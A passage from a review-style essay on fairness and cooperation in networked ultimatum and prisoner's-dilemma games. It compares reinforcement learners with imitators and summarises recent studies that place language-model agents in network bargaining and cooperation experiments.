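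Agents influence one another much more when they use the same strategy with everyone. In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2014) placed such learners on scale-free networks. Each agent used a single number between 0 and 10 as both its offer and its threshold. In every game, it compared the result of its current number with that of a random variation and moved towards the better one. Half the agents started near 4.5 and half near 0.01. In populations of 50, 200 and 500 learners, the average fell to about 0.01, whether or not agents could replace their neighbours. The learners made fairer offers only when the population also included agents with a fixed strategy of 4.5.

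De Jong and colleagues attribute the fall in offers at least partly to their learning rule, because two agents trying to match each other tend to lower each other's offers. The low offers show that learning from one's own payoffs does not produce fairness by itself, but given this effect of the rule, they are not good evidence that learning cancels any benefit of a network.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed the model mentioned earlier, in which Q-learners on a lattice were fairer than imitators. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, these agents raise, lower or keep their offers and thresholds, and they became fairer when the sizes of the two adjustments differed. The comparison with imitators keeps the lattice fixed, so finding the lattice's effect would require testing the same Q-learners on a different network.

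The review treats imitation and reinforcement learning as complementary. It cites an experiment in which imitation could account for about 62% of people's strategy choices. It also notes that researchers have hardly tested reinforcement learning directly as a model of how people decide in these games, and that other learning rules might fit the same data. A realistic population would probably include both imitation and reinforcement learning, and in several of the models of cooperation the review covers, agents cooperated most when they mixed the two.

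### What a network can do when nobody copies

When agents learn from their own payoffs instead of copying their neighbours, the network still determines who meets whom, so agents can influence one another through payoffs. But strategies no longer spread from neighbour to neighbour, so the clusters of similar agents that copying creates do not form.

In the earlier example of one (0.6, 0.6) agent among (0.2, 0.2) agents on a ring, the nearest neighbours copied the fair agent because they earned even less than it did. A learner in the fair agent's position would ignore its neighbours' earnings. It would find that it earns 2.8 with the fair strategy and 7 with the stingy one, and it would become stingy again. It would gain nothing by making its neighbours poorer, so the explanation based on spite cannot apply here.

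Patience alone would not solve this problem. Even if all the agent's partners eventually offered 0.6, it would earn 2.8 from its own offers and 4.2 from theirs, for the same total of 7. It would earn more only by demanding 0.6 while offering less. For example, it would earn 9.8 if its partners offered 0.6 but accepted 0.2. Agents that learn the two roles separately could find this combination, but if all of them adopted it, they would reject every offer.

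Either Proposers or Responders would then have to concede. A Proposer loses far more than any Responder when a low offer is refused, and under the Roth-Erev rule larger payoffs change behaviour faster, so Proposers should learn to offer more before Responders learn to accept less.

Overlap between groups could strengthen this pressure. In the earlier example of one strict Responder, a Proposer who shared six of seven groups with that Responder earned more by meeting the demand, but one who shared two did not. A learner's propensity to make an offer grows by what that offer earns, so it could discover this by trial and error, but only if the Responder stays strict for long enough.

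The test for blocking suggested earlier would simulate such learners on a ring and on a random network. Higher offers on the ring would support the idea that one Responder's repeated vetoes change what a Proposer does. Equal offers would suggest that Santos and colleagues' network results depend on local copying. Research on cooperation gives some reason to expect equal offers. According to the review, one study of reinforcement learners in a prisoner's dilemma found that spatial structure helped cooperation only when agents interacted and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods.

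### Language-model agents

Researchers have also begun to place language models in network games. A prompt describes the game and recent events, and the model responds with a choice, usually without updating a table or copying others by a fixed rule. The most closely related network studies measure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where nobody makes or vetoes an offer.

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier human experiment with LLM agents in place of people, using the same networks and payoffs. They tested nine open-weight models on a lattice of 625 agents with four neighbours each. The models behaved very differently, and the researchers chose the one closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4, for further tests. These included a network of 604 agents with 2 to 16 neighbours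 each, and versions of both networks in which partners changed every round.

| Network | Partners | Cooperation among people | Cooperation among Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | Fixed | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Lattice | Changing | 29.2% | 23.8% |
| Unequal numbers of neighbours | Fixed | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Unequal numbers of neighbours | Changing | 32.2% | 36.1% |

People cooperated about eight percentage points more with fixed partners on both networks, while the language model agents did so only on the lattice. The agents also varied less from one another than people did and responded differently to their neighbours' previous choices. A language model can therefore come close to average human behaviour but still predict poorly how people react to meeting the same partners again.

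In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave different personalities to 50 agents running on the small language model LLaMA-3.2-3B. Each agent remembered its past games with each neighbour and saw how its neighbours had recently behaved. Cooperation was highest on a regular network with four links per agent and fell as random rewiring increased. On a scale-free network, changing the personalities of the hubs, which made up less than 10% of the agents, raised cooperation from 28% to 67%. Part of this increase probably comes from the hubs' own choices, because agents choose separately for each neighbour and hubs have many neighbours.

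Most work on ultimatum games has used pairs of players. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), language-model agents offered 41.0 out of 100 on average in a single round, nearly the same as people. The models may have learned this figure from their training text, since descriptions of human results are widely available.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) is the closest study of group votes. Three copies of a model represented different groups. One chose a plan from a fixed list, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payoff. GPT-4.1 agents played 12 games with conflicting interests, each under two message conditions. Under majority rule, they passed 15 of 24 plans, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. When everyone had to agree, they passed two of 24, and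 both benefited all three groups.

The veto protected the weaker party, but it rarely led Proposers to make better offers. In 60 further games under unanimity, Qwen3-Next-80B Proposers offered a plan that benefited everyone only six times, even though the party that stood to lose had requested one in every game. When the Proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31.

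These Proposers made only one final offer per game, so they could not learn from a refusal. The agents also had no network or overlapping groups. A closer test of structural power would have language-model Proposers make repeated offers to several groups and vary how many of those groups include the same strict Responder.
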